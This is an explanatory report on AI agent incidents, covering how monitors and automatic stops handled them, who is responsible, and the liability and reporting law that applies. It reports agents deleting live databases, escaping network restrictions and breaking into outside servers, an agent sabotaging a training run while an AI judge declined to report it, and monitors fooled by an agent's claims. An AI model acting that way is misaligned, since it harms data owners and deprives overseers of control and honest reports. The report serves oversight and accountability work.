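- A new protocol will specify who decides to pause work, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

The third rule is the most important because it requires staff to have evidence that it is safe to continue a test. In June, they let the test continue before they knew how far the agents had got. Under the new rule, every alert that staff cannot clear in half an hour interrupts somebody's research, even if it is a false alarm. OpenAI was also building software to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

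The rules were tested on 20 September, when an agent in training that should have had no live internet access found a gap in the network restrictions and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, which led to confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). That is about five times as long as the rule allows for clearing a false alarm.

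This appears to be the same September case that OpenAI's monitoring flagged within 15 minutes. If so, detection was a small part of the total time, and a faster monitor would have made little difference. The staff may have taken the absence of an automatic stop as a sign that the run could continue, which would be the kind of omission error that automation bias produces. A rule for this situation would need to require that, when the automatic stop fails, the person on call stops the run before investigating.

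The outcome was still better than in July. On 19 July, about five and a half hours passed between the first alert and the first attempts to stop the runs, and the agents did far more damage in that time. In September, OpenAI also gave up training the model involved and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's improvements after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

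OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI built the monitoring after studying this attack. The estimate also leaves out false alarms. A monitor that paged staff about every run would pass the same test, but staff would soon ignore it. Even after a page, staff might have let the run continue, as they did after the June alert.

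### Anthropic's changes in August and September

Anthropic relied more on stopping the agent automatically. In August it deployed a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or leave a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The person's response time then matters less because the agent has already stopped. But a false alarm destroys a run that may have taken hours.

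The company also now advises evaluators to tell a model, for example, that it "should not access the internet" rather than that it has no access. In Anthropic's incidents, the claim of no access was false and gave Claude reason to believe that whatever it reached was simulated. An instruction remains clear even when the network is misconfigured, although a model can still disobey it.

In September, Anthropic published a hindsight test of monitoring on its three main incidents. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifier in Claude Code would have blocked two of the incidents. But the monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation. This failure is more informative than a success would have been, since the company already knew what had happened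 when it ran the test. A monitor that relies on an agent's reasoning can adopt the agent's mistake, much as the reviewer did in the shared-memory experiments by Shen and colleagues.

In the fourth incident, in January, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task, according to Anthropic's summary. A stuck agent should therefore also have a way to give up and report why. This takes almost no effort to add, though a model may not use it if it was rewarded for persistence in training.

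Anthropic had begun a security effort in April, months before it discovered any of these incidents. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort largely overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies. Anthropic also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms. It has since begun to tighten the rules for dismissing a warning. It has also given METR wide access for an eight-week independent investigation.

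### Undoing a deletion

Railway's 48-hour delay existed before the PocketOS incident, but only for deletions on its website. When a user deletes a volume there, the software schedules the deletion for later, as Abdelwahab had explained in an earlier post. The user can cancel until then.

The programming interface worked differently because customers' automatic release systems relied on Railway to carry out their commands at once. This design was reasonable when the programs using the interface did only what an engineer had written. But an agent used the same interface to carry out an action that nobody had planned.

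On 1 May 2026, a week after the deletion, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the interface would also wait 48 hours, so that "a runaway script or an overeager agent" could not erase data with one request. It also delayed the deletion of a volume's backups. These changes do not depend on the agent's judgement, and both would have helped the customer who deleted the wrong volume by hand in April.

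Because of the delay, deleted data takes up storage for two more days, and a company that wants information gone has to wait. The delay can also confuse people. In a later forum thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the user meirelon saw that the volumes were still visible and reported that deletions were failing. The volumes were waiting out the 48 hours, but meirelon had kept repeating the command. An agent could misread the situation in the same way and look for a more forceful method.

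Delayed deletion also depends on somebody noticing in time. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, the delay ends 15 hours before the office reopens at nine on Monday. Railway emails the customer a link to restore the volume, which helps if someone checks that mailbox over the weekend. The delay applies only to deleting a volume, so an agent can still empty the database inside it.

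An independent backup protects against that as well. It repairs damage instead of containing it, but it often determines whether a deletion becomes an incident for the whole organisation. To be independent, the copy has to survive the loss of the original system, and the agent must have no credential that can reach it. A copy with a second supplier meets both conditions if the company keeps the password away from the agent. This second copy costs money and creates another place from which customer data could leak.

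A company also has to test restoring from its backups. Until somebody has rebuilt a working database from the copy, nobody knows whether the copy is complete or how long the work takes. *The Challenge* had a backup, but it failed when it was needed. Testing every few months takes some of the engineers' time, but the company learns in advance how long an outage is likely to last.

### One deletion, measure by measure

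Suppose a coding agent is working in a test copy of a booking company's system. At 17:00 it finds a token in an old file and uses it to send the hosting company one request that deletes the live database. The table applies each measure to this case separately.

| Measure | Effect on this deletion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Token that cannot delete storage | Stops it | The host refuses the request |
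| Network limited to approved addresses | Stops it | The agent cannot reach the host, unless the host is on the list |
| Test copy with no route to production | Stops it | No credential within the agent's reach works on live data |
| Human approval | May stop it | The person has to read the request and understand it |
| Classifier that blocks dangerous commands | Probably stops it | It still misses some commands |
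| Delayed deletion | Saves the data but may not prevent an outage | Someone has to notice and cancel in time |
| Alert to staff | Shortens it | Recovery begins sooner |
| Independent backup with tested restoration | Shortens it | Bookings made since the last copy are missing |
| Separate identity for the agent | Nothing | The agent used someone else's token |
| Cap on rate or spending | Nothing | One request is below any practical cap, and deletion is free |
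| Gradual rollout | Nothing | The first project already had access to the live database |
| Stop button | Nothing | The deletion is over before anyone can press it |

A stop button could still prevent the agent from making things worse with an attempted repair.

Some measures shorten an outage much more than others. Suppose staff notice the problem after an hour and then need ten hours to restore a backup they have never tested. The outage lasts 11 hours. An alert after five minutes cuts it to 10 hours and 5 minutes. If the staff have practised and can restore the backup in one hour, the outage lasts two hours even without the alert. With both, it lasts 1 hour and 5 minutes. If the company backs up its data at midnight, it loses 17 hours of bookings in every case.

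If the agent had sent the customer list to a stranger instead of deleting the database, delayed deletion and backups would have been useless, because no data would have been missing. The main protection would have been limits on what the agent could read and where it could send data. A fast alert would mostly have helped the company warn its customers sooner.

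## Who inside the organisation answers when no one gave the order

Once the booking company in that example has its database back, its managers will want to know who was responsible for the deletion. This would be fairly easy to answer if an engineer had deleted the data on a manager's instructions, but nobody told the agent to delete anything.

In a chain of command, several people are normally answerable for an act, including the person who gave the order and the person who carried it out and could have objected. A superior who gave no order may also be responsible if they knew, or should have known, what was happening and failed to stop it. Armies apply this rule to commanders whose troops commit crimes, and companies apply a milder version to managers.

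When an agent itself chooses a harmful act, the person who assigned the task did not ask for that act. The agent carried it out, but the consequences fall on people and institutions. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) calls this mismatch accountability asymmetry. An agent may predict as well as an employee would that a shortcut will hide an error, but the prediction gives it no personal reason to hold back.

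The superior's position changes too, since no manager can learn of a nine-second deletion in time to stop it. It is harder to say what a manager should have known beforehand, and much of the philosophical dispute is about that question. Appointing a second agent as supervisor doesn't solve the problem. DeBardeleben cites a simulated case at Anthropic in which an agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and the AI judge reviewing its work declined to report the sabotage because it shared the objection.

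### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that there may be nobody who can justly answer for what a learning machine does. To be responsible for an act, a person has to know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines and tools, somebody usually meets these conditions. People who burn down their house with a candle are responsible, because everyone knows that candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode.

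A machine that learns while it operates upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings. Nobody in the building had told it to ignore that floor. Closer supervision may be impossible if the machine works too fast or has better information than its supervisor. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

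The argument is convincing about specific acts, since nobody at PocketOS or Cursor could have predicted that the agent would delete that volume on that Friday. It is much less convincing about kinds of act, because nine months after the Replit deletion, a company using a coding agent could know that such agents sometimes delete live data. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but treats this as a different point. That point matters more for an organisation. A haulage firm is responsible for servicing all its lorries even though it can't predict which of them will have a brake failure.

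Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, extended the problem to weapons that choose their own targets. Suppose such a weapon deliberately bombs soldiers trying to surrender. The programmers would be responsible if they had been negligent, but they may have warned the army of the risk, and a machine that learns can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. The commanding officer sent the weapon into action but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would make no sense unless it could suffer.

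Sparrow compares an autonomous weapon to a child soldier, who is too independent for a commander to control fully but not mature enough to be morally responsible. A just war requires that someone can answer for its deaths, so Sparrow concludes that using these weapons would be unethical. Giving machines something to lose would not obviously help, because DeBardeleben warns that a system with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects.

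Sparrow's conclusion is about future weapons. He grants that existing ones resemble long-range artillery, where the officer who fires accepts the risk that a shell will land off target. A company's agent is somewhere between the two. It chooses its own steps, which a shell cannot do, but it works with access that people have given it or left within its reach. The manager who deploys it accepts a known kind of risk and can reduce it by withholding a credential. Sparrow's ban does not carry over to companies, because it depends on what an army owes the people it kills. A company can reasonably accept the loss of a few files without finding someone to blame.

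In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke disagrees with Sparrow even about weapons, arguing that the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. Something similar could work in a company, where one person chooses the agent, another sets its permissions and a third gives it work. But the company must have assigned those jobs, and often an employee has simply started using an agent.

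### Tracing the act back to a person

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible because they chose to drink and drive. Similarly, the people who decided to use an agent can be responsible for what it does.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) turned this idea into a standard for designers that has two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation. Their example of a failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by checking for snow in the background. It gave good results until someone showed it a husky in the snow. The PocketOS agent failed in a comparable way, since a test copy exists to keep production safe and the agent's action did not reflect that purpose.

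Under the tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do, or be in a position to understand it. That person must also realise that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

Having a person "in the loop" is not enough to satisfy the standard of meaningful control, because that person may only press a button when a light comes on. The testers in Anthropic's approval study were all in the loop, and most let the dangerous command through. But a person can have meaningful control without approving each action, for example by deciding in advance where the system may operate.

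The standard also helps assign responsibility when the user could not have known better. A pilot should check an automatic collision avoidance system before relying on it, but the pilot also depends on engineers and inspectors. If they failed in their work, they are responsible. Designers therefore have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy. Railway's setup process did little to show Jer Crane what his token could do, so Railway is partly responsible for the PocketOS deletion.

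The difficulty is deciding how much the person has to understand. Nobody, including the developer, can fully explain why a large language model chooses a particular command, so no agent could meet the standard if it required that. A more workable reading is that someone must know what the agent can reach, how agents of its kind tend to fail, and how to stop it. A manager who could have found this out but did not is then responsible for the omission. This closes much of Matthias's gap, but not for failures that a careful person could not have anticipated.

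### Is there a gap at all?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the assumption that technology creates a gap in responsibility. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that AI makes too many people responsible.

Kiener starts with a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous to walk away as if the death had nothing to do with them. They owe the family an explanation. Kiener calls this obligation strict moral answerability. It applies to anyone who caused or contributed to a harm that they had a duty to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. When an autonomous vehicle kills someone, the engineers, testers, users and executives may all be answerable.

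This is a good account of what an organisation owes its victims. PocketOS owed the car-rental firms an explanation whether or not anyone there had been careless. But Matthias was mostly asking who could fairly be held responsible in a stronger sense than owing an explanation, and the driver in Kiener's example is blameless. Kiener replies that if people reliably answered for harm, it would be unclear why anyone still needed to blame them, unless the inquiry revealed a fault. That seems right for a first mistake, but it is harder to accept when the same manager ignores the same warning a third time.

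Kiener also points out that an organisation can't practically hold everyone answerable when hundreds of people contributed, but that singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argues that people should sometimes welcome them. This argument may be attractive for painful decisions in which every option wrongs somebody. It is of little use to a company that has lost its customers' bookings, because nobody there faced such a choice.

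### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Even without AI, responsibility can disappear when many people each contribute a little. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It can arise in a case like Amazon's outdated wiki, because it is hardly a serious offence to leave a page unrevised or to trust an AI tool the company provides.

When an AI agent is involved, more factors contribute to the outcome. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the model's own output, and the effects of tools and other agents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility may be spread so widely that it loses its force.

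Blame can also become too concentrated. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is Three Mile Island, where the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which misled them. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a pipe but chose not to shut down the reactor. Yet press releases from the plant's management and the regulator led to headlines about human error. The presidential commission recognised that the problems were systemic, but still wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

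In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver was at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

Elish does not claim that such people did nothing wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island did shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Whether they became a crumple zone depends on how their share of the blame compares with what they could see and change.

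When many people each contribute a little to a failure, one of them can become a "crumple zone", the person who takes the blame for all of it. The last person to touch the system is the easiest to name, and journalists and customers usually want a name.

### Amazon and the "user"

Amazon blamed the Kiro outage on "user error", which could refer to different people. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* quotes a source as saying that engineers let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. But someone who never used Kiro may have set up the access role that Amazon says was misconfigured.

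Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". If so, the people involved did not accurately understand what Kiro could do, and the deletion fails the tracing condition at the point of use. Responsibility then moves towards whoever granted the access and whoever should have checked it.

Amazon's managers had some control as well. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, they had set a goal of 80% weekly use and were closely tracking employees' adoption of the tool. It would be unfair to put all the blame on an engineer for using it when managers were promoting it and had not yet made peer review mandatory.

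The engineer may still deserve some of the blame. An engineer who knowingly turned off Kiro's requests for authorisation, or approved the deletion without reading the request, had real control. Even if Amazon is right about the permissions, "user error" doesn't show whether either happened, so it doesn't settle who was responsible.

### Meta's engineer who should have "known better"

Meta's remark that the engineer who followed the agent's advice should have "known better" shifted the blame to human error, as Futurism put it.

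The remark is a weak accusation, because not knowing is normally an excuse. On Matthias's account, people are responsible only if they know the relevant facts. Ignorance becomes a fault when someone should have known. Whether the engineer should have known depends on their training, how plausible the advice was and what warnings Meta had given.

The footer on the agent's post also did little to make the engineer responsible. Matthias explains that an operating manual transfers control to the operator by specifying what the machine will do, but the footer did not specify what the agent would do.

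Sparrow discusses a similar case, in which a fighter pilot fires at a target because a computer has identified it as hostile. The pilot makes the final decision but relies on somebody else's system. Meta's engineer probably had more time than a pilot and may have been able to test the advice, so it is reasonable to ask why the engineer didn't. But the same question applies to the colleague who ran the agent and the team that allowed it to post without approval.

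### PocketOS and its three suppliers

The dispute at PocketOS involved three other companies, and PocketOS could blame all of them. Anthropic could say that Cursor's software ran the command, Cursor could say that Railway accepted it, and Railway could say that PocketOS's own token had authorised it.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that each party in a chain like this is responsible for what it accepts from the one before and for what it then does. The software around the model determines whether to carry out the model's suggestion, however bad, and the end user has the final responsibility for using the chain at all. Applied to PocketOS, this rule would make Cursor answerable for sending the deletion request, Railway for accepting it, and Crane for choosing these services.

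The rule usefully stops a company from passing all the blame to its supplier, but it leaves final responsibility with the customer, who often knows least about how the parts fit together. Crane could choose whether to use Cursor, but he could not inspect the model or redesign Railway's tokens.

None of the four companies made a small contribution to the PocketOS incident, so it is not a typical case of many hands. Kiener considers two assassins whose bullets are both needed to kill the victim. Each is answerable for the death, not just for one wound, and neither can excuse the shot by pointing to the other. Similarly, Railway's immediate deletion does not excuse PocketOS's lack of a recent outside backup, or vice versa.

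The car-rental firms had no reason to work out for themselves who was responsible. They had trusted PocketOS with their bookings, so it owed them an explanation first, whatever it could later claim from its suppliers. Crane helped them rebuild their records, which was a better answer than arguing over the token.

### Blameless postmortems and accountability

A postmortem is a written account of an incident, its causes and the changes that followed. A blameless postmortem is written to find faults in the system rather than culprits, because engineers who expect punishment will leave out facts that would help prevent the next incident.

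When a fault is attributed to "the system", fixing it may become nobody's job. Agents make this more likely because nobody minds blaming them. DeBardeleben notes that, after an AI failure, it is tempting to talk as if the model itself were the organisational actor. If a postmortem's conclusion is "the agent went rogue", no person is blamed, but the agent's permissions may stay as they were. DeBardeleben prefers to say that the deployer owns the deployment and the model is a component inside it.

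Kiener distinguishes answering for a decision from being blamed for it, which removes much of the tension. A postmortem can describe which role made each decision, what that person knew and why the choice seemed sensible, without recommending punishment. OpenAI's report, for example, could have explained the on-call staff's advice on 27 June without naming anyone, and that explanation would have helped other companies avoid the same mistake.

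Anthropic's account of its three test incidents comes closer to combining the two. The company cited a "blameless postmortem culture" and said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone, although Irregular had shared the underlying misunderstanding. This resembles what Kiener calls taking responsibility, in which someone who is already answerable volunteers, so that others can hold them responsible without choosing someone arbitrarily. A company can do this more easily than an employee, who may fear for their job.

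Amazon says its long-standing internal review process, Correction of Error, draws lessons from incidents whether or not they affect customers. Yet it began its public statement on Kiro by attributing the outage to user error. Engineers notice such statements, and the next engineer who makes a mistake may be less frank in the internal review.

Blamelessness should not protect someone who knowingly disables a safeguard or hides what happened. For honest mistakes, a manager can ask whether a colleague with the same training, information and workload would probably have done the same. If so, disciplining one engineer will do little to stop the next from repeating the error.

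### Naming an owner in advance

Many of these arguments would be shorter if the organisation had decided before the incident who answers for each agent. The owner should be a named person, since a department can't answer a call at night. That person needs to:

- know what the agent is for, what it can reach and how it is likely to fail
- have the authority to stop it or narrow its permissions without asking anyone
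- explain its failures to the people they affect
- hand it over to a new owner before changing jobs.

The first three duties put the tracing condition into practice. The last duty matters because an agent can keep running on a former employee's credentials after the remaining staff have forgotten about it.

An owner who lacks the authority or time to oversee an agent is only someone the company has chosen beforehand to take the blame when it fails. An owner who checks each of 60 agents for half an hour a week has 30 hours of checking to do before any other work. Executives therefore remain responsible for how many agents they assign to each person, and for any pressure to deploy them quickly.

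*Agents of Chaos* (2026) observes that people often treat an agent's owner as the responsible party, but agents do not reliably behave as if they were accountable to that owner. When several agents trigger one another's actions, several owners may be involved. The company then needs someone with authority over the whole process, because otherwise each owner may correctly report that their own agent did what it was supposed to do.

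It is unclear how many organisations name an owner for every agent. The best available field evidence comes from the practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, which gives no percentage. They wanted each problem to have a clear owner who would fix it quickly and keep it from spreading, but they found it difficult to oversee every agent and its decisions. This shows that people who manage agents see the need for clear owners, but it does not show that their companies have met that need.

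A survey could easily overstate how many agents have an owner, because a name in a spreadsheet would count as ownership. A more informative test would be to pick ten of a company's agents at random and time how long it takes to reach someone who can switch each one off. Who paid for the survey also matters, since companies that sell agent-tracking software benefit from findings that their customers have lost track of their agents.

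## What the law requires: liability and the duty to report

Once a company has named an owner for each agent, the people harmed by a failure know whom to ask for an explanation, but an explanation doesn't cover their losses. The law deals separately with who pays for the damage, whom the state can punish, and whom the company has to tell. One incident can raise all three questions, each with a different answer. After the Medicare break-in, OpenAI apologised to the Australian government, but the police opened no criminal investigation, and the company had been free to decide whether to report the break-in.

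### Negligence

In common-law countries such as the United States, Britain and Australia, someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. Only a person or a company can be negligent, because software cannot owe anybody a duty. In a case like PocketOS, a claimant would point to decisions such as keeping a powerful token in a file the agent could read.

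In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an independent backup costs $600 a year, an agent has a 1% chance of deleting the database in any year, and the deletion would cost $200,000. The expected loss is $2,000 a year, which is more than the backup costs, so going without it would be careless. Few companies know P for their own agents, and courts rarely apply the formula so literally. They also consider what similar firms do and what warnings the defendant had, such as the news of the Replit deletion.

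The type of loss is often a bigger obstacle. Courts are reluctant to compensate people who lost only money, without any injury or damage to property, unless the two sides had a close relationship. The car-rental firms that used PocketOS seem to have lost only money. They could sue PocketOS under their contract, but they probably had no contract with Railway or Cursor. Customers can sue more easily over misleading statements, as one did successfully against Air Canada.

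### Why an employer's liability fits an agent badly

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was not careless. A delivery firm that trains its drivers well still has to pay when one of them injures a cyclist through bad driving. The victim gets compensation from someone who can afford it, and the business that profits from the deliveries bears their risks.

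Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for a wrong committed by somebody else. It does not apply to an AI agent's own actions, even when the agent does an employee's work, because an AI agent is not a legal person who can commit a wrong. Calling the software an "agent" does not change this, since an agent in law is a person or company that acts for another.

A court can get around this by treating what the agent says as the company's own statement, which works well for a support agent. But when an agent deletes data or enters a stranger's server, the claimant will usually still have to prove that a person or company was careless. A victim may therefore get no compensation from a careful company whose agent made a freak error, even though the company would have had to pay if an employee had carelessly done the same thing.

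Legislators could remove this difference through strict liability, which would make deployers liable even when they are not at fault. Companies would then have a reason to use agents only where the benefits exceed the harm. But a small firm would have to pay for harm caused by flaws in a model it could not inspect, and might not be able to recover the money from the developer.

### California's AB 316

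California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, is more modest. Defendants sued over harm allegedly caused by an AI system they developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This addresses the simplest legal form of the responsibility gap, in which the developer and the deployer both escape liability by blaming the AI.

AB 316 does not make anybody liable, so the claimant still has to prove negligence or some other ground for the claim. The defendant can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. If PocketOS had sued Cursor under this law, Cursor could not have defended itself by saying that the model decided on its own to make the deletion, but it could have said that PocketOS left a token unsecured and kept no recent backup elsewhere.

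The forbidden argument may be hard to separate from the permitted ones. A defendant cannot argue that "the agent did it by itself", but can argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the agent did. A lot will depend on how specifically the court describes the event, because a general kind of failure is much easier to foresee than one particular deletion.

### Defective products and the EU's new directive

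Under product liability, a claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The European Union's 1985 rules left it unclear whether software was a product. The revised Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law.

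A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. In judging this, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer also remains responsible for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply security updates, while the product is under its control.

The directive also helps claimants with evidence. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant records. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the product is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. This could help someone who can't tell whether a model or the tool built around it was at fault.

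However, the directive does not cover most of the losses that agents have caused so far. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and the loss of data they do not use professionally. A parent could claim for family photos that an agent erased, unless a copy was available for free. PocketOS could not have claimed for its database, nor could Baude have claimed for his lecture notes.

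Businesses in the EU therefore still rely on contracts and each country's ordinary liability law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over carelessness with AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

### How contracts divide the loss

When the victim is a customer, the contract often matters more than any of these doctrines. Suppliers of online software commonly cap their liability at the amount the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and many refuse to pay for lost data or lost profits.

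Suppose a small company pays $100 a month for a coding tool and $200 a month for hosting, and an agent deletes the company's database, costing it $50,000. Even if both suppliers were at fault and each paid its full cap of twelve months' fees, the company would recover only $3,600. The model's developer may owe it nothing under contract, because the company bought access through the tool maker. If the company's own terms limit what its customers can recover, those customers will bear much of the loss.

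Large customers can negotiate a higher cap or an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other side's losses. They need to check which losses it covers, because AI developers commonly offer indemnities against copyright claims over a model's output, and these don't cover the loss when an agent deletes something.

A liability cap binds only those who agreed to it. The security company that installed Claude's malicious package was not using Claude, so no limit in Anthropic's customer terms would apply to its claim. It would have to sue under the general law, where carelessness and a recoverable loss are difficult to prove.

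Contracts can also affect who learns about an incident. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their agreements require suppliers to report incidents that begin on the supplier's systems and reach theirs. It points out that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the party that caused the incident held the main evidence and examined it only after some outside event. A victim needs those records to prove a case, so a right to see the logs may be worth more than a slightly higher liability cap.

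### What insurers exclude

Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard generative AI exclusions to general liability policies, which cover injury to other people and damage to their property. The exclusions were drafted by Verisk, which writes policy wording that much of the industry uses. They are optional, so two businesses with similar-looking policies may have different cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that removes cover for claims arising from almost any use of AI.

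The general liability exclusions would make little difference to a case like PocketOS, because such policies usually do not count electronic data as property. Cyber insurance is more likely to pay, since it commonly covers the cost of restoring data and income lost during an outage. But some cyber policies pay only after a security failure, such as an outsider's attack, and at PocketOS the company's own tool deleted the data with the company's own token. A deployer should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers this kind of mistaken deletion.

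Insurers can usually absorb one customer's large loss, but a flaw in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims in the same week. Some still see a market for AI cover. In 2025 Armilla, a company backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, began selling insurance against legal claims that arise when an AI tool performs badly.

### Why nobody may have committed a crime

Being liable for compensation is different from being guilty of a crime. Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to access, modify or impair computer systems without authorisation, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Comparative Guide*. To commit the basic access offence, a person must intend to cause the access and know that it is unauthorised. Britain's Computer Misuse Act has a similar test, and the main US hacking law refers to someone who "intentionally" gains access.

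These requirements protect people who enter a system by accident, but they also make the laws hard to apply when an agent breaks in unasked. If an employee tells an agent to break into a competitor's server, the agent is the employee's tool and the employee is guilty. In the Medicare case, OpenAI asked for statistics about skin medicines. There is no sign that anyone there intended the agent to enter the server, and nobody seems to have known about the break-in until weeks later.

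Under Australian law, prosecutors can attribute intention to a company that authorised or permitted an offence, including by having a culture that encouraged or tolerated it. OpenAI's training, which had sometimes rewarded AI agents for getting round broken tools, could be compared to such a culture. But Parliament wrote the rule for the conduct of employees, officers and agents in the older legal sense, and a court would have to interpret it very broadly to apply it to a model's learned behaviour.

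A person who discovers an intrusion and deliberately lets it continue is in a much weaker legal position. That person then knows the facts and can choose how to respond, so a prosecutor has a state of mind to prove.

The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime over the Medicare break-in, had not begun investigating, and saw no need for further action at that stage. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* adds that Albanese did not directly answer when a journalist asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. The police statement doesn't settle the question either, since the police had not investigated.

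Avinash Singh, a lawyer quoted in *Humans or robots?* (Taylor, 2026), says that no current Australian offence covers harm caused by AI without human intent or negligence. But existing offences may still apply when a person is at fault, for example if their gross negligence causes death or injury, even if they were using AI.

### Australia's rapid review

The Australian government commissioned a rapid review in September 2026, after OpenAI reported the break-in. The prime minister's department ran it with agencies including Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate. On 10 November the government published 18 recommendations and accepted them all, but it did not publish the findings behind them.

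Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the official text of the most relevant ones:

- Recommendation 3 is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including reports of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents.
- Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to encourage prompt reports of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for those who disclose them.
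- Recommendation 8 asks the Attorney-General's Department to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation, a new "failure to prevent" offence, or both.

The new offence would apply to a company if a model it developed behaved harmfully and the company had not taken "reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

By accepting these recommendations, the government has agreed only to consider an offence, which is less than some headlines suggested, and nobody has published a draft. Its plans for reporting are firmer. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says the government will set up a regulator that can impose significant penalties, as part of AI legislation it plans to introduce in 2027. The companies covered would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents and allow independent evaluation of their models.

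A parliamentary committee then published its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, with 46 recommendations, none of which has changed the law yet. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the committee wants the leading laboratories to actively monitor risks, meet clear reporting deadlines, and give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. It also calls for accountability when agents do tasks that people or companies would otherwise do.

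### How a "failure to prevent" offence works

Bribery law already has such an offence. Prosecutors used to struggle to prove that anyone senior knew about a bribe paid by a company's overseas salesperson, and a company could benefit if its managers deliberately avoided asking. Britain's Bribery Act 2010 therefore made it a crime for a company to fail to prevent bribery by someone acting on its behalf. Australia adopted a similar offence for the bribery of foreign officials in 2024.

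In the Australian version, a prosecutor must prove that an associate of the company, such as an employee or contractor, bribed or tried to bribe a foreign official for the company's gain. The prosecutor does not have to show that any manager knew. The company has a defence if it can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent the bribery, such as training, checks on middlemen and controls on payments.

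A director of Skansen Interiors, a small British office refurbishment firm, paid bribes to win contracts. New management discovered the bribes and reported them to the authorities. At the trial in 2018, the company argued that a business of its size did not need elaborate policies, but the jury found its procedures inadequate. The judge imposed no punishment because Skansen was by then dormant and had no assets.

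Australia may extend the model further. In August 2026 it opened a consultation on an offence of failing to prevent modern slavery (Carolino, 2026, *Consultation opens for planned criminal offence for ‘failure to prevent’ modern slavery*).

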